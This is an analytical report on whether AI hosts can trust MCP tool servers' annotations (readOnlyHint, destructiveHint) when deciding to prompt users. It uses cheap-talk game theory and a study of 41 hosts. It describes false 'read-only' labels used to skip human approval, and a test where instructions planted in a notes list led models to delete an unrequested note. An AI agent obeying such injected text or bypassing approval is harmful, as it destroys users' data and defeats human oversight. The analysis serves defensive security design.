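# When a tool server's description of itself can be believed: cheap talk, verifiable disclosure and agent tool metadata

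## What do tool servers say about themselves, and who acts on it?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that connects applications built on large language models to outside data and software. Anthropic announced it in 2024, and other large AI and cloud companies have since adopted it. By July 2026, developers were downloading its main programming libraries nearly half a billion times a month, according to the project that maintains the standard (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An application that supports MCP can use tools that its developers neither wrote nor inspected, and most of its information about what those tools do and whether they are dangerous comes from the tools' authors.

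The host is the application the user works in, such as a coding assistant or a chat program. It runs the model, forwards the model's tool calls and decides whether to ask the user first. A server is a separate program, often by an outside author, that offers tools. A tool is a single operation the model can call, such as looking up the weather, querying a database or deleting a file. Inside the host, a connector that the specification calls a client exchanges messages with servers. Many of the specification's rules are written for clients, but the host's developers are responsible for following them.

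A host finds out what a server offers by requesting its list of tools. According to *Tools* (2026), a page of the Model Context Protocol specification, each entry in the list has a name, a free-text description and a formal schema of the inputs the tool accepts. It may also have annotations, which are short machine-readable statements about the tool's behaviour. The host passes the names and descriptions to the model. When the model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, the host sends the call to the server, either immediately or after asking the user. The server carries out the call and returns a result. None of these messages contains the tool's code, so a tool's author can describe it one way and program it another.

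A server's self-description consists of its tools' descriptions and annotations. The descriptions guide the model, which picks tools almost entirely by name and description, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The annotations are for the host's own code, especially the part that decides whether a call needs the user's approval.

### Four hints and their defaults

MCP's maintainers introduced tool annotations in the March 2025 revision of the specification. Four of them describe a tool's behaviour, and each is optional and either true or false. For each of the four, a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog gives the default and something a host could do in response.

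| Annotation | Meaning when true | Value if absent | Possible response by the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | false | If true, skip the confirmation dialog |
| destructiveHint | The tool's changes may destroy something, not only add to it | true | If true, show a warning before the call |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect | false | If true, retry safely after a failure |
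| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside entities, not a closed domain | true | If true, check the output for untrusted content |

A host is therefore supposed to assume that an unannotated tool is destructive and open-world, and neither read-only nor idempotent. Setting destructiveHint to true adds nothing to these defaults. Only the reassuring values (read-only, not destructive, idempotent, closed-world) add information, and each gives the host a reason to take less care. The false annotations that do damage will therefore mostly be those that make a tool seem safer than it is.

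Tool authors can also honestly disagree about what the annotations mean. Nuxt, a web framework with a toolkit for building MCP servers, gives example annotations in its documentation. It labels a tool that creates records as neither read-only nor destructive, a tool that deletes them as destructive but idempotent (deleting twice has the same effect as deleting once), and a tool that updates them as non-destructive. But an update can permanently overwrite the old value, and other people who classify tools count irreversible overwriting as destructive. The meaning of openWorldHint is even less definite, because "outside" might mean beyond the local machine or beyond the company network, depending on where the server runs.

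### The rule about trust

According to the specification's tools page, clients "MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers". The reference page for the project's TypeScript library, Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, states that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers. This warning covers even the display title.

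In his review of the proposed annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's two creators, wrote that the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but he wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer argued in the same discussion that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. As a compromise, the maintainers called every annotation a hint, told clients to distrust hints by default, and let each client decide how much weight to give a hint based on what it knows about the server.

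That answers Spahr-Summers only in part, because the answer now depends on what "trusted" means. A company that runs its own servers behind a login has good reasons to trust them apart from their annotations, while someone who has installed a stranger's server from the internet has few. The March post concedes that most clients ignore this difference and treat a server as trusted once it is installed. By that standard, the stranger's server is trusted too, and clients can rely on its annotations.

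A host can fall back on asking the user before every tool call. The overview of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification says that hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool. But this "must" is in lower case, and the same document makes its key words binding only when they are in capitals. The tools page does use capitals, but only for a recommendation that a human who can deny tool calls SHOULD always be in the loop. The overview adds that MCP cannot enforce such principles at the protocol level, so the people who write hosts decide whether to ask the user.

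None of this changed in the current revision of the specification, dated 28 July 2026. That revision reworked much of the protocol, removing the opening handshake and the sessions that linked one request to the next, but the list in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) does not include any changes to the four annotations. Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026) announced in November, in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, that the maintainers plan to release the next revision on 30 March 2027.

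The March post listed five proposals for more annotations, including a set of trust and sensitivity annotations that GitHub and OpenAI staff wrote together after running into gaps in production. The maintainers formed an interest group to consider such proposals together. The group's founding document, Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* (April 2026), lists four draft proposals for discussion and allows the group only to make recommendations. The hints from March 2025 are still the only standard terms for describing a tool's behaviour.

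### What hosts do by default

*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) examined how much of this reaches the user in 41 popular open-source hosts: 25 applications and 16 software development kits (SDKs), the libraries programmers use to build their own agents. For each host, an AI coding agent read the source code to trace what happens to an ordinary MCP tool call under default settings. A second agent, from another vendor, retraced 20 of the hosts and reached the same outcome for each.

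Of the 41 hosts, 32 send the model's tool calls without an approval step. They include all 16 SDKs and 16 of the 25 applications, among them well-known ones such as Cline, Goose, Open WebUI and n8n. Seven hosts, including VS Code, Gemini CLI and the editor Zed, prompt the user before ordinary calls. Of the other two, Qwen Code, which began as a copy of Gemini CLI, has replaced the prompt with a language model that classifies calls, and Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, decides from the annotations.

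For all but those last two hosts, 39 in total, a destructive hint changed nothing on the path that the researchers examined. Some would have prompted anyway, and the rest ignore the hint. This is a little less damning than it sounds, because the defaults already tell a host to assume that an unannotated tool is destructive, and a host that prompts for everything already treats every tool the way the specification wants it to treat the most dangerous ones. A more telling test is whether a reassuring hint can remove a prompt, and the study records two cases where it can.

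By default, VS Code asks the user to approve tool calls, but it skips this prompt for tools marked read-only and for servers that run in a sandbox, an enclosure that limits what they can touch. Codex CLI reads more of the hints, three of the four. It skips the prompt if the annotations describe a tool as non-destructive and either read-only or closed-world. Nuxt's model tools for creating and updating records would run without approval because they are marked non-destructive and closed-world, while the deleting tool would trigger a prompt.

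In both programs, then, one true-or-false value that the server's author chose can determine whether a person sees the call. Codex CLI also runs tools marked read-only in parallel, so the user's task finishes sooner, according to *MCP readOnlyHint in Codex CLI* (2026), a blog post about the feature. Its author hopes that the speed will encourage more server authors to annotate their tools, but it gives them an equally good reason to mark a tool read-only when it isn't.

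Yao and colleagues also tested some of the hosts with a small server of their own, whose one dangerous tool deleted notes from a list and was annotated as destructive. When told to delete a note called "old draft", the coding agent opencode and four SDKs deleted it without showing a confirmation prompt. Codex CLI and another coding agent, Crush, showed a confirmation dialog, and cancelling it stopped the call. When no user was present to answer, Codex CLI rejected the call.

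A harsher version planted an instruction in the list of notes, telling the model to delete a second note the user never mentioned. The researchers tried this on the four SDKs with five inexpensive models. The models differed greatly in how often they followed the instruction, and one never did. In the runs where the annotation was the only safeguard, it was accurate every time, but no part of the host acted on it, and all 180 attempts at the unwanted deletion succeeded.

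These figures describe default settings rather than actual use. Operators can switch approval on, and 12 of the 16 SDKs offer an option or a hook for it, since their makers consider approval the application developer's job. The figures also cover only open-source hosts. The researchers paired each of 269 destructive tools with each of the 25 applications and found no enforced human approval in 60.7% of the pairs, weighted to represent the registry. When they added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code, Claude Desktop and Cursor, the share fell to 47.5%. This is almost exactly the share expected if all seven required approval for every destructive call, though the researchers assessed these applications only from their documentation.

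A server can in principle ask the user a question by having the host relay it, which MCP calls elicitation. Only 6 of the 32 hosts without an approval step show such questions by default. Support is spreading. Anthropic made the feature generally available in Claude and Claude Code for its individual paid plans on 24 November 2026, according to ITmedia's *MCPサーバがスキルも提供する「Skills over MCP」 ClaudeとClaude Codeで何ができる？*. Wider support alone would not change much, because few servers ask. Yao and colleagues estimate that with universal support, the unapproved share for the 25 applications would still be 56.7%.

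They estimate a far larger effect if every host applied the specification's defaults and prompted for each tool not annotated as read-only or non-destructive. The unapproved share would then drop from 60.7% to 5.4%, and the remainder would be destructive tools wrongly annotated as read-only or non-destructive. Users would also face more prompts for harmless tools. Among tools that an automatic filter flagged as destructive but inspection showed were not, the share of pairs with a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Users who must approve so many harmless calls would have good reason to want hosts to trust the harmless tools' labels.

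### A worked example: one tool in ten

Suppose a host must decide whether to ask the user before running a tool, and one tool in ten is unsafe. Asking interrupts the user, which counts as a loss of 1, but prevents the harm because the user refuses the unsafe call. Running an unsafe tool without asking counts as a loss of 50, and running a safe one without asking counts as no loss. The numbers are invented, and the assumption that asking prevents the harm is generous, because Yao and colleagues counted whether a human decision blocks the call, not whether users read what they approve.

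If a tool has probability p of being unsafe, running it without asking causes an average loss of 50 × p, while asking always causes a loss of 1. The host should therefore ask whenever p exceeds 1/50, or 2%. With no other information, p is 10%, so running every tool without asking would cause an average loss of 5 per tool. Asking causes a loss of only 1, so the host asks about every tool.

Suppose that every tool carries a truthful label, "safe" or "unsafe". The host runs the safe tools without asking the user and prompts only for the unsafe tenth. This takes an average of 0.1 prompts per tool instead of 1, so truthful labels save the host and its user 0.9 prompts per tool.

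All three policies appear in the study. The 32 hosts without an approval step run everything without asking, the seven that prompt ask about nearly everything, and Codex CLI uses the label to decide whether to ask. The 32 may be right if unsafe tools are rare enough. If only one tool in a hundred were unsafe, the expected loss per tool would be 0.5 for running everything without asking and still 1 for asking. The rate may well be that low for a programmer who connects an SDK to their own servers, but someone who installs servers from a public registry has less reason to assume so.

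Economists would call the server a sender and the host a receiver, because the server knows something the host does not and sends a message before the host acts. Programs have no interests, so "the server" is shorthand for the people who write and run it, and "the host" for those who set its defaults on the user's behalf. The sender's private information is called its type, which here is whether the tool is safe or unsafe. The message is the label, which in MCP would be an annotation such as readOnlyHint.

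The prior is the receiver's belief about the type before any message arrives, which in the example is a 10% chance that the tool is unsafe. The posterior is the belief after the message, and it depends on how often each type sends that message. Suppose 900 of 1,000 tools are safe and all 900 carry the label "safe". If 10 of the 100 unsafe tools carry it too, the posterior probability that a labelled tool is unsafe is 10/910, or 1.1%. That is under the 2% threshold, so the host should run the tool without asking. If 50 of the unsafe tools carry the label, the posterior is 50/950, or 5.3%, and the host should ask.

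Acting on the label is better than always asking as long as no more than 18 of the 100 unsafe tools are falsely labelled. With 10 false labels, the harm they let through adds 500 to the host's loss, and asking about the other 90 unsafe tools adds 90. The average loss is 0.59 per tool, compared with 0.1 if every label is honest and 1 if the host always asks. Hosmer advises ignoring annotations from untrusted servers, which here means leaving the posterior equal to the prior. That is right only if safe and unsafe tools are equally likely to carry the label; otherwise it discards useful information.

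So far the number of false labels has been taken as given, but the people behind the servers choose it, and their choice depends on what they expect hosts to do. The last term is therefore equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour, and the receiver's beliefs match what senders of each type do. In the example, truthful labelling saves the most when the host runs tools labelled "safe" without asking. This is an equilibrium only if the people behind an unsafe tool gain nothing from having it run without asking, or would lose at least as much from the false label as they would gain.

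## Can a free, uncheckable claim carry information?

A tool annotation is free to set, the host cannot check it against the tool's code, and the protocol has no penalty for a wrong one. Economists call such free, unverifiable and non-binding messages cheap talk. Cheap talk can still be useful, as when two people who want to meet tell each other where they are standing. Each believes the other because neither would gain from lying. How much a host can learn from a server's claim therefore depends on how far the server's author wants what is best for the user.

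### When every author wants the same answer

In the running example, one tool in ten is unsafe, and the host should ask the user unless the chance that a tool is unsafe is below 2%. Suppose all developers want their tools to run without the user being asked. If hosts began to run every tool labelled "safe" without asking, developers would add the label to the 100 unsafe tools in each 1,000 as well, since it is free and removes the prompt. All 1,000 tools would then carry the label, and the posterior probability that a labelled tool is unsafe would be 100/1,000, the same 10% the host started from. Because 10% is above the 2% threshold, hosts would go back to asking about every tool.

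That leaves a pooling equilibrium, in which every tool carries the label and the host ignores it. Game theorists call this babbling. To confirm that it is an equilibrium, we also need to specify what the host would do if a tool arrived without the label. Bayes' rule gives no answer for a message that nobody sends, so the host may believe anything, including that the chance is still 10%. With that belief, the host asks with or without the label, so no author gains by removing it.

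The same construction works for any cheap talk, as a 2025 game theory lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains. If the receiver treats all messages alike, the sender may as well always send the same one, and if the sender does that, the receiver is right to ignore it. This is true even when both sides want the same thing. MCP's rule that clients should distrust annotations by default could therefore be self-fulfilling. Authors have little reason to get annotations right if they have no effect, and hosts have little reason to read careless annotations. Finding that annotations are uninformative under that rule would not show that they would be uninformative under a different one.

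With aligned interests, babbling is only one possible outcome. In the running example, it is the only one that matters, because every author wants the prompt gone. The lecture gives the example of an employer who asks applicants how good they are, and all of them say they are good. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves a similar result for a model of conflict in which one side can send a free message before both decide whether to cooperate. Hostile and peaceful senders alike prefer a cooperative opponent, so every equilibrium is babbling. But if a message costs one type even slightly more than the other, some information can get through. This is why lying costs matter so much later in the report.

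### When interests differ by a little

Many tool authors want their tools to ask the user before running in some cases. A vendor whose tool wiped a customer's files would lose the customer, so it wants some caution with dangerous operations, though less than the user would choose. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) works out how much information such a sender can convey.

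Let t, a number between 0 and 1, be the autonomy a tool deserves. At 0 the host should ask the user about every call, at 1 it should run every call without asking, and in between it should ask about only some calls. The server knows t. The host knows only that all values of t are equally likely, and after hearing the server's claim it grants a level of autonomy a. The host's loss is (a − t)², which is smallest when a = t. The server's loss is (a − t − b)², which is smallest when a = t + b. Both sides know b, the server's bias. Because the host's loss is squared, its best choice is the average of the values of t that the claim leaves possible.

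The host cannot learn a tool's exact value from the server's claim. Suppose b is 0.05 and the host believes each claim. A server whose tool deserves 0.5 will then claim 0.55. If the host corrects for this by subtracting 0.05 from every claim, the server will claim 0.6. As long as the host infers an exact value from each claim, the server can choose that value, and it will choose one that is too high by b.

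Vague claims can remain credible because they make small exaggerations impossible. If the only claims in use are "low", "medium" and "high", a server cannot get the host to grant it just 0.05 more autonomy. It can only move up to the next claim, which may bring more autonomy than even the server wants.

To find out which vague claims hold up, divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, with one claim for each. On hearing a claim, the host grants the midpoint of its interval. Now take a tool exactly on the boundary between two neighbouring intervals, the lower of length L and the upper of length M. The lower claim brings autonomy L/2 below the boundary, and the upper claim brings M/2 above it. The server's favourite level is b above the boundary. If the server preferred one of the claims here, servers just across the boundary would prefer it too, and some of them would make the wrong claim.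 So the server at the boundary must be indifferent, meaning that its favourite level is equally far from both midpoints:

L/2 + b = M/2 − b, and therefore M = L + 4b.

Each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it. With N intervals, the first of length L, the lengths are L, L + 4b, L + 8b and so on, and together they must add up to 1. The sum is N × L + 2N(N − 1)b, so

L = (1 − 2N(N − 1)b) / N.

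Each interval must have positive length, so N intervals are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) measures language models against the same formulas.

With b = 0.05, three intervals give 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6, which is allowed, and four give 1.2, which is not. The first interval has length 0.4/3, or 2/15. Each later interval is 0.2 longer than the one before, so the second has length 5/15 and the third 8/15. The cuts are at 2/15 and 7/15, or about 0.13 and 0.47. The host grants about 0.07 after the lowest claim, 0.3 after the middle one and 0.73 after the highest.

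The lowest claim is precise, but the highest covers more than half of all tools, so a tool that deserves complete autonomy gets 0.73, the same as one that deserves 0.47. The higher claims are broader because servers are tempted to exaggerate upwards. Each has to cover enough tools that a server exaggerating to reach it would get more autonomy than it wants. This is a problem for MCP's hints, because their informative values are all reassuring, and cheap talk leaves reassuring claims the vaguest.

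The table gives the most informative equilibrium for several biases, calculated from the formulas above. The last column compares the host's average loss with its loss when it learns nothing, which is 1/12.

| Bias b | Distinct claims | Range covered by the highest claim | Host's loss, relative to no information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.74 to 1 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.47 to 1 | 19% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 to 1 | 42% |
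| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 to 1 | 73% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 100% |

Two intervals require 4b to be less than 1, so the server can convey nothing once b reaches 1/4. Just below that point, the host can learn much only from an admission that the tool belongs near the very bottom. At the other end of the table, where the disagreement is small, a bias of 0.05 still lets the host avoid about four-fifths of the loss it would suffer if it knew nothing.

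The vagueness hurts servers too. Within each interval the host's choice is right on average, so the server's average loss is the host's average loss plus b², and anything that makes communication more precise helps both by the same amount. More generally, Crawford and Sobel show, under some further assumptions, that before the server learns its type, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof that interval equilibria exist and supplied a corrected proof, so the theorem still holds.

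The model does not guarantee that the two sides will reach the best equilibrium. At b = 0.05 there are three equilibria, with one, two and three intervals, and the one-interval equilibrium is babbling. The usual criteria for discarding implausible equilibria rule out none of them when messages are free, according to *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025). That paper's own criterion does not single out the most informative equilibrium in this model either. A criterion that Chen, Kartik and Sobel proposed in 2008 does, under certain conditions. In practice, people have to agree on what the claims mean. A standard like MCP can help by defining its terms precisely.

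### From a dial to a yes-or-no decision

In the model, the host can set autonomy anywhere between 0 and 1, but an approval prompt either appears or does not. Restricting the host to two choices does not by itself make claims useless. If the losses stay the same and the host can choose only 0 (ask every time) or 1 (run without asking), it prefers 1 when it expects t to be above 1/2, and the server prefers 1 when t is above 1/2 − b.

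With b = 0.05, the server claims "safe" whenever t is above 0.45. Tools with that label have an average t of 0.725, so the host does better to run them without asking. Unlabelled tools average 0.225, so the host asks about them. The label is useful but slightly too generous, because the host would have asked about one in eleven of the labelled tools, those with t between 0.45 and 0.5, if it had known their true t.

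As b grows, the server's author applies the label to more dangerous tools. At b = 1/2, the author wants every tool to run without a prompt, however dangerous, and labels them all. A single coarse label therefore carries information as long as authors want a prompt for at least some of their own tools. Someone who publishes a tool to steal data never wants a prompt, and neither does an author who bears none of the harm and only finds prompts annoying.

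### When the truth does not change what the server wants

*Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) studies senders who care what the receiver does, but whose preferred action doesn't depend on the truth. One of its examples is a salesperson on commission.

The central condition is that every message the sender uses must leave it equally well off. If one message brought the sender a better response than another, the sender would always choose it, whatever the truth. This condition allows more informative communication than one might expect, as the paper's think tank example shows. The think tank advises a lawmaker who can pass reform 1, pass reform 2 or do nothing. One reform is good and the other is bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker will pass a reform only if the chance that it is good is at least 3/4. The think tank's payoff is 2 if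 reform 2 passes, 1 if reform 1 passes and 0 if neither does.

Simple honesty fails because the think tank would recommend reform 2 every time. But suppose it recommends reform 2 whenever that reform is good and also one time in three when it is bad. A recommendation of reform 2 is then right 3/4 of the time, which leaves the lawmaker indifferent between passing and rejecting it, and the lawmaker passes it half the time. Recommending reform 2 therefore gives the think tank 2 × 1/2 = 1 on average. Recommending reform 1 also gives it 1, because the think tank recommends that reform only when it is good and so the lawmaker always passes it. The think tank's recommendations are believable because the lawmaker's doubt about reform 2 removes any gain from departing from this pattern.

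An approval prompt does not allow this. Lipnowski and Ravid note that when there is a single reform to accept or reject, neither side can do better than with no information. In the running example, the server always wants its tool to run without the host asking first. It cares only about the chance of that happening, so the chance must be the same after every message it uses. The host's beliefs after the various messages must average out to its prior of 10%, so at least one message leaves its belief at 10% or more, and the host asks after that message. It must therefore ask after all the others as well.

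The messages could still carry some information. One might lower the host's belief to 5% and another raise it to 15%, but neither brings it below 2%, so the host acts as it would have without them. Likewise, if unsafe tools were rare enough for the host to run everything without asking, no free claim by such servers could make it more careful with the unsafe ones.

Adding intermediate responses, such as a warning or a sandbox, does not make the label informative either. As long as servers always prefer less caution, and hosts use less caution the safer they think a tool is, every server will choose the message that brings the mildest treatment. The think tank's claim can be informative because evidence against one reform is evidence for the other, so the lawmaker's decision is not a matter of more or less caution. A broker, another of Lipnowski and Ravid's examples, can credibly tell a client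 whether to buy or sell because it earns a fee either way, but no server author profits equally whether or not the host shows a prompt.

Comparisons between tools are a partial exception. *Clearly Biased Experts* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2008) shows that an expert whose motives are known can still be credible when reporting on several things, because praising one means praising another less. Suppose a server offers two tools, and the host knows that one is unsafe but not which. Without a message from the server, the host asks the user to approve each tool. If the server names the safe one, the host can run that tool without asking and keep asking about the other. A developer who values both tools equally has no reason to lie, since one tool gets past the prompt whichever the server names, but an attacker who needs the unsafe tool to run does. MCP's annotations also do not force a comparison,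 since a server can mark all its tools as read-only.

This failure to communicate hurts even authors. An author who does not yet know whether a tool will turn out safe would prefer honest labels, which let the tool run without the host asking nine times in ten, to a host that always asks. The host would gain from honest labels too. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) proves a general form of this: when the truth does not affect what the sender wants, cheap talk is efficient only if the sender is certain to get its favourite action, which here would mean that the host never asks. In every other case, both sides could do better if the sender could commit in advance, which free talk does not allow.

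### Authors who are honest by habit

This reasoning assumes that authors say whatever serves them, but many do not. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* cites experiments in which people are reluctant to lie even when lying would do them no harm. In the studies that Hasani Balyani and colleagues review, laboratory subjects who play Crawford and Sobel's game often reveal more than the most informative equilibrium allows. An author may also fill in the annotations truthfully without thinking about approval prompts.

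How much honesty does the host need? Let f be the share of unsafe tools that carry the label "safe", and suppose that all safe tools carry it. Of all tools, 90% are then safe and labelled, and 10% × f are unsafe and labelled. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a labelled tool is unsafe is

0.1f / (0.9 + 0.1f).

The host should run labelled tools without asking if this is below 0.02. Multiplying out gives 0.1f < 0.018 + 0.002f, so 0.098f < 0.018 and f must be below 0.184, which gives the limit of 18 in every 100 unsafe tools.

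The threshold depends on the prior and on the harm. If p is the share of tools that are unsafe and H is the loss from running one unasked, with a prompt still costing 1, the condition becomes

f < (1 − p) / (p × (H − 1)).

| Share of tools that are unsafe | Highest tolerable f if the loss is 50 | Highest tolerable f if the loss is 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | any | 20% |
| 5% | 39% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 18% | 1.8% |
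| 20% | 8% | 0.8% |

For tools that can do serious damage, the label has to be almost perfect. The threshold also falls if safe tools often go unlabelled, because a label is then weaker evidence that a tool is safe. If only half of the safe tools carry it, every percentage in the table halves, but the "any" entry for rare, milder harm does not change. A false label counts towards the 18% whether its author is a thief or an honest person who misread the definition of "destructive".

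Suppose some authors always label their unsafe tools truthfully, while others, the strategic ones, add the false label whenever it helps them. If hosts act on the label, every strategic author will use it, so hosts can rely on it only if strategic authors make up less than 18% of this group. If they make up half, the host should ask the user about every labelled tool. Even occasionally running labelled tools without asking would fail, because lying is free and any chance of avoiding the prompt makes it worthwhile.

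The label's usefulness depends on whether authors of unsafe tools are honest, and 82 per cent honesty is a lot to expect from a group that includes anyone who built a tool to do harm. Most authors of safe tools will label them correctly because they benefit from telling the truth, so surveys that average over all authors will make the label look more reliable than it is for unsafe tools.

Crawford and Sobel's model may not predict how informative annotations are if developers use language models to draft them. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight language models the sender's role in Crawford and Sobel's game, told each one the state, its bias and the payoffs, and collected 39,569 messages. The models typically stated the true value plus their bias, almost to the decimal, rather than a vague interval. On a scale from 0 (messages reveal nothing) to 1 (messages reveal everything), they averaged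 between 0.82 and 0.96 depending on the bias, compared with 0.18 to 0.53 in the most informative equilibrium. The averages leave out one model, which broke the required format too often. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

The experiment does not show that models are honest senders, because it did not test what they do when vagueness would benefit the sender. The receiver was a statistical procedure fitted to the models' own messages, so it subtracted the exaggeration, and a vaguer message would only have raised the sender's loss. A host that reads an annotation has no such record to learn from, and if it takes the claim literally, an exaggeration of b produces an error of b.

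The share of false labels is also likely to change once hosts start to use the labels. Almost all the hosts that Yao and colleagues examined ignored the destructive hint, so a false label gained its author nothing with most users. Even a dishonest author then has no reason to lie, and most false labels will be mistakes. Once a popular host skips the prompt for tools marked read-only, a false label benefits its author. Authors who did not care before may change their labels, and people with harmful tools have a new reason to publish them, which raises the share of unsafe tools and lowers the share of false labels the host can tolerate.

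One small host may be able to trust labels for a long time without trouble, because few authors will write their annotations with it in mind. If most hosts do the same, authors will change their behavior. Suppose that 10 of every 100 unsafe tools carry a false label today, all by mistake, so a host that trusts labels loses 0.59 per tool. If widespread trust leads authors to add the label to another 10, the loss rises to 1.08, and the host would do better to ignore the labels and always ask.

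## Which claims does a server have reason to get right?

An author who would lie about one annotation may have reason to tell the truth about another. In some hosts, wrongly setting readOnlyHint to true removes an approval prompt, which many authors would welcome. Wrongly setting idempotentHint to true can lead a host to repeat a payment that has already gone through, which hurts the author's own customers.

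*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) offers a way to sort such claims. In its example, an employer with a demanding job and an easier one to fill asks an applicant, Sally, how able she is. If able people find the easier job boring and less able people find the demanding one too stressful, Sally has no reason to lie. But if the demanding job pays more and the employer can hardly monitor her work, she wants it whatever her ability, and the employer learns nothing from her answer.

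These situations differ in when the speaker wants to be believed. Farrell and Rabin call a claim self-signaling if the speaker would want the listener to believe it when it is true but not when it is false. They call a statement about plans self-committing if the speaker has a reason to do what she said once the listener believes her. Self-commitment matters for annotations too, because an author who runs a server on their own machines can change a tool after the host has read its annotations.

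Farrell and Rabin accept that babbling is always an equilibrium but find it absurd when the speaker has no reason to lie and both sides understand the words. People start from the usual meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker wants them to believe it. A host's developers can ask the same question about each annotation, which is less drastic than ignoring every annotation.

### What authors gain from a false hint

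An author whose tool really is read-only wants the host to know, since prompts slow users down. Many authors whose tools write data want the host to believe the same thing, for the same reason, so readOnlyHint fails the second question wherever it removes a prompt. Codex CLI's "writes" approval mode depends heavily on this hint. According to *The Writes Mode* (Vaughan, 2026), a tool runs without approval in this mode if it is marked read-only and not marked destructive, and the user must approve all other calls. *The Writes Mode Permission Primitive* (Vaughan, 2026) warns that the mode does not check whether the annotation is true.

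Setting destructiveHint or openWorldHint to false fails in the same way. Under Codex CLI's default settings, setting openWorldHint to false can help remove a prompt. A false closed-world claim can also lead a host to skip checking a tool's output for planted instructions. The developer of a web search tool bears little of the resulting harm, because a stranger wrote the instructions and the user loses the data.

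Falsely setting idempotentHint to true can hurt the tool's author. Suppose a call to a non-idempotent payment tool times out, and the host retries it because it relies on the hint. If the first attempt failed before any money moved, the retry completes a sale, which is worth 1 to the author. If the first attempt went through, the customer pays twice, and the author loses 20 in refunds and complaints. Let q be the chance that the first attempt went through. The author wants the retry only if 1 − q is greater than 20q, so q must be below 1/21, or about 4.8%.

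Suppose the completed sale is also worth 1 to the customer, but a double payment costs them 50. The customer then wants the retry only when q is below 1/51, or about 2%, so the author and the customer disagree only when q is between 2% and 4.8%. Above that range, even a selfish author wants the host to know the truth. These numbers are invented, but an author who shares the cost of duplicates will usually have a much smaller bias about retries than about prompts.

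The idempotent claim also comes close to being self-committing. If hosts believe it and retry automatically, the vendor has a reason to make it true, because a server that discards duplicate requests avoids the refunds. Belief in a readOnlyHint instead gives the vendor a reason to leave the hint in place after adding a feature that writes data, since the tool can then still run without prompts. The incentives around idempotentHint matter only once hosts act on it, and Codex CLI's approval rule does not use it.

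### When an admission is believable

Few authors gain by declaring a tool destructive. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always asks for approval when a tool has a destructive annotation, even if it is also marked read-only. A harmless tool's author has no reason to trigger that prompt, so a host can usually believe a destructive annotation. But a destructive tool's author doesn't want the prompt either, so the annotation is rare. In Farrell and Rabin's terms, it passes the second question but fails the first.

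A host also loses little by believing a mistaken admission. In the running example, the unnecessary prompt is a loss of 1, while believing a false denial is a loss of 50. Suppose that 60 of 100 unsafe tools and 90 of 900 safe ones carry a destructive label. Most of the labelled tools are then safe, but 60 of the 150, or 40%, are unsafe, so the host should still ask about all of them.

How many authors admit that a tool is dangerous depends on how clients treat tools whose authors leave the annotations out. Under the specification's defaults, clients treat a missing annotation the same as an admission of danger. Codex used to be more lenient. It required approval only if a tool was marked as not read-only and also as destructive or open-world, so authors could avoid the prompt by leaving out readOnlyHint, even on a tool they had marked destructive. A February 2026 code change, *fix(core):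 require approval for destructive MCP tool calls*, made the destructive annotation enough to require approval.

An admission that a tool is destructive is weaker evidence when the tool's author wants the approval prompt. Anthropic's Agent SDK lets developers require approval for a particular tool, but in some modes a classifier can approve the call in place of the developer's approval code. Anthropic advises developers to prevent this by setting destructiveHint to true, because the SDK treats a missing hint as false for these calls. The documentation's example tool looks up the temperature, so a developer who followed the advice for that tool would declare a harmless lookup destructive.

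Automatic templates also produce admissions that nobody chose to make. In a feature request titled *MCP plugin*, a developer proposes that a tool generator mark its "find" tools as read-only and its "delete" tools as destructive. These labels may well be accurate, since the same generator produces the tools, but they depend on the kind of operation and are not evidence of the author's willingness to accept a prompt. A "delete" tool that only moves records to a recoverable bin would get the same label as one that erases them.

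A company that calls a rival's tool dangerous is not admitting anything. It can make the claim in a free-text description. If it offers several vendors' tools through its own server, it could also annotate its competitors' tools as destructive and its own as safe, and the resulting confirmation prompts would put its competitors at a disadvantage.

### Four kinds of author

How far the same annotation should be believed depends on who bears the consequences if it is wrong. The table compares four typical authors, assuming that hosts act on the annotations.

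| Author | Would they want a false readOnlyHint believed? | Would they want a false idempotentHint believed? | Likely reason for a wrong annotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer running an internal server | Rarely, because the employer bears the damage | No | Misjudging what the tool can do |
| Vendor paid per call | Often, because prompts reduce the number of calls | Only if fees for duplicates exceed refunds and lost customers | Wanting fewer prompts |
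| Hobbyist | Perhaps, for convenience | No | Copying or omitting annotations |
| Attacker | Yes, if the attack needs an unseen call | Only if repeated calls help the attack | Deliberate deception |

The employer is most like Sally when she has no reason to lie, but even employers dislike permission prompts. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Custom Internal App (MCP Server) Started Requesting Permission to Run All (read-only)*, a developer complains that ChatGPT has begun to ask a client's staff for permission to run tools annotated as read-only. The developer says the prompts disrupt the staff's work and that trying the other annotations did not fully prevent them. The developer apparently had nothing to hide, but still chose annotations by their effect on the prompts.

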